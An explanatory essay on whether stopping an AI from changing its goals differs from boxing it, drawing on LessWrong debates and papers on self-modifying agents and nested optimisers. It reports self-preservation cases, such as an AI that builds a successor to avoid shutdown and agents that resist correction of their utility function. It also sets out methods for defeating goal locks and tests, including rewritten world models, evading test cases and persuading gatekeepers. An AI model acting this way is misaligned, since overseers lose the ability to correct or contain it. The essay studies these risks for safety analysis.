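# Does stopping an AI from changing its own goals amount to boxing it? Protected goals and nested optimisers

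## The claim, where it comes from and what it assumes

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems change how they work as they learn, and a capable enough system could in principle also change its goals. Under a common safety proposal, the AI may improve its knowledge and skills but may not change the part of itself that sets its goals. "Goal lock" here means any restriction of this kind. The objection is that an AI that writes some of its own code could unintentionally produce code that pursues a different goal, and a lock on the original goal would not prevent this. The designer would then depend on confining the whole system, as she would without the lock.

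### Terms

An AI's goal system is the part that determines which outcomes it ranks above others. A car's satnav has a simple one. Switching it from "fastest route" to "avoid tolls" changes how it ranks routes but leaves its map unchanged. Theorists usually picture the goal system as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with better outcomes getting higher numbers.

Self-modification is any change that an AI makes to the code, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a trained system) or stored procedures that determine its later behaviour. The writable part of an AI is everything that the system or its training can change, which may not be the whole system.

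Boxing limits an AI's channels to the outside world so that it can do little harm whatever its goals are. Biologists handle unknown samples in a sealed glovebox for the same reason, since the seal protects them whether a sample is harmless or deadly. A goal lock stops the AI from changing its goals but doesn't limit its access to the outside world.

An optimiser is a process that searches among options for those that score high on some objective, as a flight-comparison site searches itineraries for the cheapest. A host is the system inside which a sub-program or learned component runs, such as a web browser, which runs the scripts on every page it opens. A nested optimiser is an optimiser that arises inside a host and may have a different objective from the host's. Similarly, a company may want loyal customers but pay its salesman by commission, so he works out whom he can push into the largest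 contract this month. The company's aims have not changed, so a rule against changing them would not have prevented this.

### The exchange of January 2013

In an earlier exchange on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological futurists, a correspondent saw no reason for an AI ever to change its overriding goal. Clemmensen (1998) replied by asking what would stop some researcher from giving an AI the ability to change its goals.

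The objection took its sharper form in January 2013, in the comments under Joshua Fox's post "Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan" on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI. SI was the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One commenter wondered why anyone would let an AI modify itself, since an AI that does so stupidly will probably break, and a malicious one can wreck its safety features. The commenter preferred an AI with fixed code. It could not repair its own bugs, though it might report them, and it could become more intelligent only by improving the data it works on, which could include a database of useful reasoning methods.

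The same commenter defined a "non-self-modifying" program as one that can neither make arbitrary changes to its own source code nor make its behaviour match that of an arbitrary program. The second condition is much harder to meet, and the commenter recognised that a rich enough database might let the AI effectively modify itself. To prevent this, they proposed allowing only valid methods. A method could estimate a statement's probability and, if it was above 90%, work out what follows from the statement, but it could not simply set the probability to zero. Someone else in the thread pointed out that an AI with no access to its own code could still write a new program and commit itself to simulating it, which would be slower than real self-modification but would cause largely the same problems.

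A critic then challenged the database itself, arguing that any AI smart enough to worry about must be able to make arbitrary changes to an internal store of knowledge and skills. That store is in effect a Turing-complete programming language, meaning one that can express any program a computer can run. As the AI grows, the store fills with fragments of AI-written code that act on one another, until nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole. In the critic's view, forbidding the AI to modify its goal system is then another way of boxing it. This only postpones the problem unless the designer has a provable method of ensuring that no program deep in the AI's growing skill set ever starts to act like a nested mind with goals different from its host's. When the first commenter pressed for an explanation, the critic said that human-like learning requires an AI to write code that it later uses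 for cognitive tasks, and that fixed, hand-written algorithms working on a passive database will not reach human-level intelligence.

The proposal locked all of the AI's code, while the reply is about locking only the goal system. This difference doesn't weaken the reply, because locking all the code also locks the goals, and both locks leave the database open.

### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the reply runs like this:

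1. An AI with general intelligence has to write procedures that it will later use in its own thinking.
2. It writes them in a language that can express any computation.
3. Some computations are optimisers, and an optimiser can have any objective.
4. A lock on the host's goal system fixes the host's goals. It does not fix the objectives of the procedures that the host writes.
5. So a nested optimiser with a different goal can arise in the writable part while the lock holds perfectly.
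6. Safety therefore depends on containing those procedures, which is boxing, or on proving them harmless.

Whether general intelligence requires self-written procedures is an important empirical question. The critic asserted that it does but offered no evidence. The proposer had already conceded that a database of reasoning methods might be too inflexible to make an AI superintelligent.

The claim about language is partly true by definition, since a Turing-complete language can express every computation. But it also assumes that an AI's procedures need such a language, which is an engineering question. A designer might instead supply a weaker language or filter what the AI writes, and only experience would show whether the resulting AI was still useful.

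Steps 3 and 4 are matters of logic. A route planner is a program, so a language that can express every program can express route planners to every destination, including bad ones. And fixing the contents of one component leaves another free to change, unless something ties the two together. The host could tie them together by judging each new procedure against its locked goals before adopting it. But the protection would then come from that check, and the lock would work only as well as the host could read its own code.

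The steps show only that harm is possible. A language that can express every program can express harmful ones, but it does not follow that an AI would ever write one, much less that the program would gain enough influence over the AI's actions to matter. Those are also empirical questions, and the 2013 thread contains no estimate of either. In effect, the critic argued that if nobody can predict how the fragments will interact, the burden of proof falls on anyone who assumes they will stay harmless.

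The last step can also be challenged, because containment and proof are not the only options. Tests, inspection and monitoring all give evidence short of proof, and engineers certify aircraft on such evidence. The critic would presumably call this more postponement, because a test covers only the cases that somebody thought to try. Requiring proof is reasonable for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible, but that requirement does not follow from the premises.

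"Boxing under another name" is also a slight overstatement, because a host with sound, fixed goals at least tries to write procedures that serve those goals, whereas a box doesn't help in this way.

### Why an AI might guard its goals without a lock

One reason for wanting to lock an AI's goals is the fear of breakage and sabotage. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes another reason, which is that a highly intelligent agent might replace its goal with a trivially achievable one and from then on strive only to survive.

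By contrast, Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems will, unprompted, protect their utility functions from modification. He counted this among the "drives" of advanced AI, meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

Omohundro gives the reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk from March 2008. A change to an AI's own software affects its whole future. A more efficient algorithm helps it forever after, and a subtle change to its goals does harm for just as long, as judged by its current goals. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist. It would then work against everything it had set out to do. An agent that can foresee this has a strong reason to prevent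 it, since the surest way to score highly on its current utility function is to keep maximising it.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the stored function has the value zero. The function might take up so much storage that the agent benefits from deleting unused portions. An agent in a conflict might gain by adding a desire to retaliate, even to its own detriment, to its utility function and then showing the new function to its opponent as a deterrent. He thought the first two unlikely in practice and the third more interesting.

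The argument needs conditions, and Everitt and colleagues worked out which. They modelled an agent that can replace its own utility function, or its own policy (the rule by which it picks actions), at any moment. The agent they call realistic values an action at time $t$ as

$$Q_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

Here $h_k$ is the history of actions and observations up to time $k$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent scores the entire future with $u_t$, the utility function it holds now. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over futures in which later actions come from whatever policy the agent has by then. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function, along the course of events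 that actually unfolds.

The result fails if either feature is changed. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will hold at that moment. Everitt and colleagues imagine one that plays chess through a text interface with a bug, which lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. The agent submits the command, reaches the highest value the formula permits, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and has no reason to keep playing chess. A realistic agent would foresee that using the bug would make its future self play worse, so it would not use it. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present utility function but predicts it as if it would always follow its present policy. It is indifferent to whether it modifies itself, and may damage itself by accident.

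So Omohundro's drive holds for agents that foresee the effects of their modifications and judge those effects by their current goals. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do to it, and Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. They also warn that if the designers got the utility function wrong at the start, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

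Philosophers have since disputed whether rationality by itself requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that it does not, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal by the time it fails to take the means to it. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic replied with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the wish to do so unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic holds that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, since she still has the goal then and pressing is a necessary means to it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is closer to Omohundro's view, finding that even agents with randomly selected desires are biased towards preserving them.

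This dispute matters less for the design of a lock than one might expect. One of the paper's authors agreed in the same discussion that AIs might plausibly have preferences that judge the whole future by their present values, and that a superintelligence could keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. Whether an agent keeps its goals then depends on how its designers build it, as it does in the formal model.

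### What is left for the lock to do

An AI of the realistic kind has no motive to change its goals, apart from the unusual cases Omohundro listed. It can still change them by mistake, through one misjudged edit or many small ones whose effects add up. A lock on the goals mainly guards against these mistakes. It may also stop hedonistic agents, which do have a motive to change their goals, as long as they find no way around it.

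Omohundro doubted that barriers to self-modification would last, because an AI with a reason to change itself would treat them as problems to solve. It might build proxy agents to do the computations it could not do itself, or it might add an interpreted layer on top of its locked code and rewrite that layer's instructions without changing the code underneath. Omohundro described this layer five years before the 2013 thread, where it appears as the writable database. But Omohundro's AI builds the layer to pursue the goals it already has, whereas the critic on LessWrong feared that the layer would come to pursue different ones.

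A host that guards its goals has as much reason to refuse a procedure that would work against them as it has to refuse a new utility function. Omohundro's argument supplies that motive. It gives no assurance that the host will recognise such a procedure when it writes one, and the answer will differ from one kind of system to another. Four questions bring out the differences:

1. What does the lock cover? It may protect a function in memory, all of the program's code, or only the objective that the designers use in training.
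2. What remains writable? This includes whatever training can change, as well as what the AI changes for itself.
3. How could a second goal enter? There has to be some route by which an optimiser with a different objective arises in the writable part and comes to influence what the system does.
4. What guarantee would exclude it? The answer should state what somebody would have to prove, about which part of the system and under which assumptions.

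## A utility function in protected memory

The most literal goal lock keeps the utility function in memory that the rest of the AI cannot write to. Ordinary computers already protect memory this way. A processor runs code at different privilege levels, called rings. The core of the operating system runs in ring 0 and can change anything on the machine, while programs such as browsers run in ring 3. If a browser tries to overwrite the core's memory, the processor blocks it.

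In a 2012 LessWrong discussion, one participant pointed to these rings as evidence that a designer can make some parts of an AI harder to modify than others. A sceptic asked which ring would hold the part that chooses what to say to the user. The participant replied that this choice involves nearly all the parts of an AI that nobody has built yet. Someone else suggested putting the utility function in ring 0, the input and output code in ring 1 and the plans in ring 3. Another commenter described how to turn such an AI to a different goal without modifying ring 0.

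### How rewritten predictions change the goal

The method works because a utility function only scores outcomes, and some other part of the AI has to predict them. Call the utility function $U$ and the world model, which does the predicting, $w$. For each available action $a$, the world model predicts an outcome $w(a)$, and $U$ gives that outcome a number. The agent picks

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\, U(w(a))$$

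which is the action whose predicted outcome scores highest. The lock protects $U$. The world model has to stay writable, because an AI that can't revise its predictions can't learn about the world.

Suppose an AI manages a reservoir. Its utility function $U$ counts the households that will have water next month. A rival function, $Q$, counts the electricity that the dam generates. The AI has three options, with these invented numbers:

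| Action | True outcome | Outcome that the rewritten model reports | Score from $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the water | 10,000 households, 2 MWh | 1,000 households, 90 MWh | 1,000 |
| Release half | 7,000 households, 50 MWh | 1,000 households, 90 MWh | 1,000 |
| Release everything | 1,000 households, 90 MWh | 10,000 households, 2 MWh | 10,000 |

With an accurate world model, the AI holds the water. The rewritten model works out the true outcomes and finds the action that is best for $Q$. It then outputs a good result for that action and bad results for the others. $U$ still counts households correctly, but it now gives the highest score to releasing all the water, so the AI empties the reservoir as a $Q$-maximiser would.

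The same construction works for any $Q$. Take two outcomes, $x^{+}$ and $x^{-}$, with $U(x^{+}) > U(x^{-})$. Such a pair exists unless $U$ scores every outcome equally, in which case there is no goal to protect. Let $a_Q$ be an action that maximises $Q(w(a))$ under the honest model, and define the new model as

$$w'(a) = \begin{cases} x^{+} & \text{if } a = a_Q \\ x^{-} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

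Then $U(w'(a))$ is highest only at $a_Q$, so the agent picks $a_Q$. If the new model does this at every decision, the agent maximises $Q$ even though $U$ has not changed. The proof also holds for a world model that gives probabilities, because $w'$ can assign probability 1 to $x^{+}$ or $x^{-}$.

To find $a_Q$, the new code has to predict the real outcomes of the actions and then search for the action that $Q$ ranks highest. The code that replaced the world model is therefore a nested optimiser with its own objective, and the locked function merely gives its top score to whichever action that optimiser picks.

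Code outside the world model can also make a protected $U$ ineffective. No AI can compare every possible action in a complicated world, so some code has to propose a shortlist. If that code offers only "release half" and "release everything", the AI will choose to release half even if $w$ is accurate and $U$ is intact. The decision code must also use $U$. One participant in the 2012 discussion observed that even code in read-only memory has no effect if the AI bypasses it.

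The proof shows that the lock permits a change of goal, but it gives no reason to expect one by accident. A random fault is unlikely to assemble a complete planner for a different goal, but smaller distortions don't require one. An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted score will tend to pick actions its model overrates, because an overrated action looks better than an equally good one rated correctly. If the reservoir AI overestimates next month's rain, it may release water that the town needs. A developer could make this worse by keeping whichever prediction code produces the highest-scoring plans, since that favours code that overestimates scores.

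### Testing the predictions

As a fix, one participant in the discussion considered testing the world model on cases with known answers and cutting the utility score drastically if it failed, but thought this too weak to be useful. A harmful modification could identify the test cases, leave those predictions unchanged and falsify the rest.

Tests work well against ordinary faults. If a fault corrupts one prediction in a hundred, 300 randomly chosen tests will miss it only about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. But a rewritten model can contain far fewer errors. In the reservoir example, the AI still releases everything if the rewrite only swaps the predictions for holding the water and releasing everything, and leaves the third one correct. With a million possible actions, the same swap would falsify only two predictions, and 300 random tests would almost certainly miss both.

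Known answers also come from the past or from situations people can test safely, but the most important predictions are about actions nobody has taken. The forecast of 10,000 households turns out to be false only after the AI has emptied the reservoir. Nobody learns whether the forecast for holding the water was right, because the AI didn't hold it.

If the checker gets test results from gauges and cameras whose software the AI can change, the AI can falsify the results along with the prediction. The same participant considered forbidding changes to the input and output code that raise the utility score enormously, so that the AI could not feed itself the illusion that somebody was constantly pressing its reward button. The difficulty was distinguishing such a change from one that turns a bad plan into a great one, which would also raise the score enormously.

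Another proposal left the utility function out of ring 0 because utility functions are complicated and any error in ring 0 crashes the machine. Ring 0 would hold a small, reliable program that stops the AI from making dangerous changes to itself. The sceptic answered that there is no good reason to call such a program small without knowing what it would contain. To reject the rewritten reservoir model, the program would have to recognise a false prediction about an untried action, which would require its own world model, about as good as the one it was checking. Another participant noted that putting all the self-modifying code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) forces the AI to act through a limited interface, which brings back the boxing problem.

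### Helpers and successors

Ring 0 protects a function on one machine. The commenter who described the rewritten predictions also asked what would happen if the AI, instead of modifying itself, wrote a nearly identical AI to run on hardware obtained elsewhere. The copy's function would be unprotected unless the original protected it. A rule against self-modification wouldn't apply, because the original would be unchanged. The sceptic added that an AI able to affect the outside world could build an agent that changes the original's hardware.

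An agent with an accurate world model would normally build helpers that serve $U$, because other helpers would do worse by its own standard. A different goal could still enter if the agent misjudges what it has built, or if it builds a simple helper that needs few resources but, like the salesman on commission, pursues a goal that only approximates $U$.

The agent might even have a sound reason, given its current goal, to build a helper with a different one. Suppose an AI wants only to make paperclips, and its programmers are about to switch it off. It could promise to look after their welfare, but they have no reason to believe it, because it would break the promise as soon as doing so produced more paperclips. It could make the promise credible by altering its own utility function. A locked AI can't do that, but it could offer to hand over its work to a successor that cares about the programmers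 and still makes plenty of paperclips. The change of goal would then happen in a new machine, despite the lock. Here the new goal is kinder than the old one, but if somebody else were making the threats, the same reasoning could produce a successor with a worse goal.

A goal lock closes this route only if it covers every system the agent builds and everything those systems build in turn. The same condition applies to corrigibility, which means that an AI lets its human operators correct it or shut it down. Operators gain little from being able to switch off an AI if it has already built a helper they can't switch off.

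It is hard to decide what counts as building. An AI copying itself to a rented server plainly counts, but an AI persuading an engineer to change the design of the next model is a less clear case. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) treat influencing the development of a future AI as an indirect way for an AI to manipulate its own implementation, along with manipulating its human controller and exploiting its own bugs. They also point out that self-modification may be impossible to define when an agent is part of the environment it acts on, because no clear boundary separates the two. A designer who can't define the forbidden products could restrict the means of making them, such as network access, money and conversations with engineers, but that would be boxing in the ordinary sense.

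### Why an agent might leave its predictions alone

An AI that is able to corrupt its own world model may have no wish to. Everitt and colleagues concentrate on this question of motive, because they think it would be hard to keep a highly intelligent agent from working out how to modify itself. In the version of their model that matters most here, the agent's utility function never changes, but nothing restricts its behaviour. At each step it chooses a pair

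$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\ \pi_{t+1})$$

where $\check{a}_t$ is what it does in the world and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy it will follow at the next step. The available policies can include every computer program. Rewriting the world model counts as a change of policy here, since it changes which actions the agent will pick.

A lock on $U$ restricts behaviour so little because, as they observe, every policy is optimal for some utility function. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the latest action is the one the policy would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises that function. An agent that can adopt any policy can therefore behave as if it had any goal.

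The protection comes instead from how the realistic agent values the future. Everitt and colleagues proved that if its first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal, its later ones will be too. To see why, suppose the agent is acting optimally at time $t$ and considers a next policy that would do worse than $\pi_1$ after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, adopting that policy would have lower expected utility, as judged at time $t$, than keeping $\pi_1$. An optimal agent will therefore not choose it, so the agent is still acting optimally at time $t+1$, and the argument repeats.

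In the reservoir example, the AI would use its accurate world model to predict that installing the rewritten one would leave 1,000 households with water instead of 10,000, so it would refuse. But this works only while the accurate model is in place. If a fault or an intruder replaces it with the rewritten model, the AI will use the rewritten model to judge any proposal to remove it, and could wrongly predict that removal would be a disaster.

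The theorem leaves other gaps that matter for a locked utility function. It covers changes to the agent but not to the observations the agent receives. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess-playing agent might still tamper with the chessboard program to get high rewards without winning. They also assume that modifications do not alter the agent's beliefs about what it will observe.

Another gap is that the agent may stop improving its world model. An agent may never discover that its model is wrong unless it sometimes tries actions that look inferior. Such exploration typically lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. It would then keep its original goal, but also its errors about the world.

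### Small errors that grow

The theorem also assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy, which is probably impossible in any complex environment. Tětek and colleagues asked what happens when the agent falls slightly short. They define an $\epsilon$-optimiser as an agent whose choice has an expected discounted utility at most $\epsilon$ below that of the best available choice. They kept the utility function fixed and let the agent change its policy, so their result applies even when a lock on $U$ never fails.

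They found that if the agent begins as an $\epsilon$-optimiser, the utility that it can expect to lose from step $t$ onwards, compared with keeping its first policy, may be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

up to a constant factor. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the most utility that any agent can collect when each step is worth at most 1. The reason for the growth is that a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{\,t-1}\delta$ when the agent makes its first choice. That choice may cost up to $\epsilon$, so $\delta$ can be as large as $\epsilon/\gamma^{\,t-1}$, which rises exponentially with $t$.

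With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the most an agent can collect is 10. The limit on the loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it has reached 10, the full amount. For example, in an environment with two actions, one worth 1 each time and the other worth 0, an agent could take the good action for 66 steps and then adopt a policy of always taking the bad one. Judged from the first step, this plan loses less than 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent looks further ahead, and the limit takes 918 steps to reach the maximum.

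Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. An error in the utility function, the world model or the discount factor costs such an agent something, but the possible loss does not grow over time, because the agent makes no change that would look harmful by its nearly correct view. If the probabilities in its world model are never off by more than $\epsilon$ for any event, the loss is at most

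$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$$

With the same numbers as before, the bound on the agent's loss is about 1.65 out of a possible 10. This comes closest to a guarantee for the ring-0 design, but it requires the error to stay small for every history and every action. The rewritten reservoir model assigns probability 1 to outcomes that will not happen, so its error is 1, the largest possible. The bound is then 18, which is more than the agent could ever lose, so it offers no protection.

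These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will do so badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that no operator steps in to correct it. They also concede that the late losses don't matter to somebody who values the future as little as the discount factor implies. The losses are serious if the designers care about the long term and introduced discounting only to make the calculation manageable. An agent's awareness of its own fallibility may not make it more reluctant to modify itself, because in this model its reasoning about its fallibility is open to the same error.

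The two papers together imply that whether an agent keeps acting on its goal depends on the quality of its judgement. A perfect optimiser with accurate predictions preserves its goal in practice without any lock on its behaviour. A slightly imperfect one may come to act against its goal even though its utility function never changes. Locking the policy as well would prevent this deterioration, but it would also stop the agent from improving how it makes decisions.

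### What the lock achieves

Ring 0 does prevent some failures. Neither a bug in an ordinary program nor a single misjudged edit by the AI can overwrite $U$, and the hedonistic chess player can't replace its utility function. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an agent that can choose only its original utility function reduces to an ordinary agent, though it may still tamper with its observations.

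An unchanged $U$ also gives inspectors a fixed standard. They can count the households that have water and compare the number with what the AI predicted. A large gap shows something is wrong with the world model, although the inspectors find out only afterwards.

The lock can also serve as one safeguard among several. A participant in the 2012 discussion compared protected rings to a lid over a dangerous button. If a hand slips once in a hundred times, somebody will open the lid and press the button by mistake only once in ten thousand times. The sceptic agreed that adding such layers to an already sound system is sensible, but objected to relying on them as the main guarantee of safety. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a nested optimiser looking for a way to serve $Q$ would open the lid in order to press the button.

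The lock would be a guarantee only if someone proved that, whatever world model the AI installs, the action with the highest predicted score will actually score within an acceptable margin of the best available action. The proof would also have to cover the code that proposes actions, the sensors that supply evidence, and every helper the AI might build.

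## An AI that writes the code it thinks with

The AI that the 2013 critic had in mind could add a second goal to its store of self-written procedures just by breaking a hard problem into parts, without any fault or intruder.

### Where a second goal could come from

Suppose an AI's goal is to build houses. It can't work out a whole house at once, so it starts a sub-program to design the stairs. If the sub-program ranks designs only by the quality of the stairs, it may propose an excellent staircase that leaves no room for a kitchen. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses this example to argue that a subgoal should keep pointing back to the main goal, so the sub-program should value stairs only as parts of houses. In another of the paper's examples, an agent that wants to save the world starts a sub-agent to make money. The sub-agent may suggest plans that seem only to make money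 but would destroy the world to make more money.

Giving the sub-program the whole goal would put a second house-builder inside the first and leave the problem as large as before. To judge how much floor a staircase may take up, the sub-program would have to consider the bedrooms, the budget and the owner's bad knee. So the host passes down a short description of what it wants, which leaves things out. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent can get a subsystem to do a task, rather than convince the wider system that it is doing it, without handing over the entire goal system. If the host keeps whichever stair designs pass a quick test of sturdiness, it will collect designs that are good at passing the test, and some of those won't be sturdy.

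In both cases the host deliberately starts a sub-program for a particular purpose. Eventually, though, it will have split a problem as far as it can and will have to try things and see what works. If the range of candidates is rich enough, some will be optimisers themselves, and the host may select one because it performs well. That optimiser's objective only has to be helpful in the cases the host checked. It will probably be a simplification of the host's goal, since a candidate that repeated the host's entire search would save no work. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a process searching for a way to make pizza finds an optimiser whose objective is to knead dough and chop ingredients.

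Search is the most troubling of these routes. Demski and Garrabrant think it might not be very hard to align subsystems that humans design completely, or subgoals that an AI sets deliberately, but they doubt that anyone can design every subsystem so explicitly. Their main real example is evolution, which selects for reproduction but has produced animals that want many other things. Their account makes the 2013 argument more concrete by describing how a nested optimiser could arise in ordinary work. It doesn't indicate how often that would happen, and the survey contains no experiments.

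A designer might prefer sub-programs that are not agents, such as a plain search through possible staircases. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a powerful optimiser has an incentive to become an agent, because agents are better at getting results. Their argument is weak for a program that lists staircases and sorts them, but stronger for a task that requires long-term planning, such as making money.

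### Testing code that nobody has read

The host could test each procedure before relying on it. Demski and Garrabrant use a simple case to work out how much testing can establish. Somebody needs a program that prints 1 for ever, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. She can't understand the code, so she can only run it and watch the output.

Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. Let $W_p$ be the time that program $p$ takes to print its first 0, with $W_p = \infty$ if it never does. Among programs of length $L$, the longest wait that eventually ends in a 0 is

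$$BB(L) = \max\{\,W_p : p \text{ has length } L \text{ and } W_p < \infty\,\}$$

To be completely sure of a random program of that length, she would have to watch it print $BB(L)$ ones. $BB(L)$ is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The average case is hardly better, because the number of programs of length $L$ grows exponentially, and $BB(L)$ divided by an exponential still outgrows every computable function.

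A real computer's limited memory puts a computable upper limit on the wait, but the limit is too high to be useful in practice. A program with $n$ bits of memory and no input must start repeating itself within $2^n$ steps. For 100 bits that is about $10^{30}$ steps, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

These figures apply to someone who demands certainty and can't read the code. Most programs that work well for a month will work well the month after, but a nested optimiser that can detect a test may behave well just to survive it.

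### What a lock protects and what a box protects

If neither good intentions nor testing can rule out a second goal, the designer has to limit the damage that goal could do, which is the purpose of a box. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to a longer paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, examines how well boxing would work for an Oracle AI, a confined AI that only answers questions.

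| | Goal lock | Box |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The AI's goal system | The world outside the AI |
| What it protects against | The rest of the AI | The AI as a whole |
| What it leaves unrestricted | What the AI does in the world | What the AI's goals are |
| How it can fail while the barrier holds | Other code determines what the AI does | The AI persuades somebody outside to act for it |

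Goal protection and boxing are separate safeguards, and an AI can have one without the other. An AI that can't change its own goals might still have internet access and control many robots, and a boxed AI might be free to rewrite its goals.

The difference matters less once the AI acts on the results of code that can run any computation. Such code can make the AI serve any goal while its utility function stays intact, as the rewritten predictions did at the reservoir, so the lock alone doesn't rule out any behaviour. To rule some out, the designer must limit what the self-written code can cause, by restricting either which of its results reach the AI's decisions or what the AI may do in response to them. Either restriction is still a box, placed around the store of procedures instead of the whole AI.

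Stopping an AI from changing its goals is therefore not the same as boxing it. But if the AI writes the code it thinks with, protecting its goals makes it safe only when combined with this kind of inner box or a proof that the code is harmless.

### How well boxes work

Engineers understand the physical side of boxing fairly well. An Oracle AI could be kept inside a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, with no manipulators and little or no control over moving parts. The developers could bury the cage in a concrete bunker and surround it with explosives for a gatekeeper to set off. Simple barriers are safer than complex ones, because an AI might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock through a blinking light, but it couldn't break through a wall without limbs.

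An oracle's weak point is its conversation with people, because it must tell them things to be useful, and what it tells them can change what they do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this by playing a boxed AI against people who would receive $10 if they didn't let him out. He talked his way out in three of five games. Five games for small stakes are weak evidence about trained gatekeepers, but an AI more intelligent than a human might be more persuasive than Yudkowsky was.

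Developers can slow persuasion by restricting the oracle's answers. If it may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each answer carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, so the oracle needs about 5,000 answers to convey a kilobyte. Developers can also reset the oracle after every run, which prevents some long-term plans. They can put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate with each other, so that a lie succeeds only if all of them tell the same one. They can also check a random sample of the answers, as long as they choose the sample after the oracle has replied.

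*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concludes that every design should include physical confinement, but that this is not enough to make an oracle safe. It still recommends boxing, partly because a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. For example, libertarians and communists would want an autonomous AI to have different values, but they could agree on an oracle that stays in its box and answers accurately. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, raises the worry that boxing is only a temporary solution, because somebody less careful may build an unboxed AI. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could help make the situation more stable.

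A box inside the AI avoids some of these difficulties. Its gatekeeper is a program, and an offer to cure every disease won't affect a program that only checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1. It also takes very little effort to reset a procedure's working memory or to compare its answer with those of differently written procedures.

On the other hand, an inner box has to let more through. A person may be satisfied with "yes" from an oracle, but a host that uses a stair designer needs the whole design. The more intelligence it takes to judge what comes out, the more likely the host is to judge it with code it wrote itself, and then part of the gatekeeper is inside the box. Demski and Garrabrant sketch an agent in which one part forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable, it may decide to fool the first. They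 admit that the design is unrealistic, but they draw from it the sensible rule that an agent with intelligent parts should not rely on outsmarting them unless there is a strong account of why it always can.

### Emulating a goal without acting on it

In the discussions of 2012 and 2013, defenders of the lock replied, among other things, that read-only hardware lets a lock hold against any software, and that emulating a mind with another goal does not by itself make an AI act on that goal.

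Both points are correct. A chess program that looks several moves ahead also works out its opponent's best replies, so it spends much of its time searching for ways to beat itself. This search is harmless because the program's fixed code uses the results only to predict what the opponent will do, and never plays those moves on its own behalf.

The commenter who proposed an AI with fixed code made a similar point about web pages. A page that can run any computation could simulate a whole browser, but it would gain no control over the real one, and the user could always tell that the simulated one was fake. Others in the thread objected that people already install programs because of web pages, and that most people would fall for a good imitation of a browser, just as they fall for phishing. The first commenter answered that researchers could learn to distinguish the AI's output from that of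 trusted programs, or could avoid looking at the AI's output at all.

When somebody asked why anyone would write a program and never look at its output, the proposer replied that the AI would control only some of the output. A researcher who asked for the probability of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, should get the figure directly from the AI's store of beliefs, without the AI choosing its answer. A critic objected that an AI that controls its memory also controls its beliefs. The proposer replied that this AI would be very restricted in what it could do to itself, and probably could not delete things freely.

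By this point the defence depends on the rules for changing the store, and no longer on the read-only hardware. The analogy with the browser is also weaker than it looks, because an AI that thinks with its own code does something very like consulting web pages about what to do next, which a browser doesn't do.

### Filtering what the AI writes

One participant in 2013 suggested that a filter could reject every invalid change to the store, as a proof checker rejects invalid proofs. The comparison is encouraging because a short, simple program can check a proof that no human could follow.

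A proof checker can do this because validity is local. Each line of a formal proof must follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules, so the checker can test the lines one at a time, regardless of what the theorem is for. Some faults in programs are local in the same way. For instance, a filter can reject a procedure that reads outside its own memory or tries to add a number to a name.

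Goals are harder to locate in a single piece of code. Suppose the reservoir AI writes a procedure that scores plans by how much electricity they would generate, to help forecast the town's income. It also writes one that returns the highest-scoring plan from any list, which is useful for almost any task. Any reasonable filter would accept both. But if a third procedure uses the first to score plans and the second to pick one, then sends that plan to the dam, the store contains an electricity maximiser.

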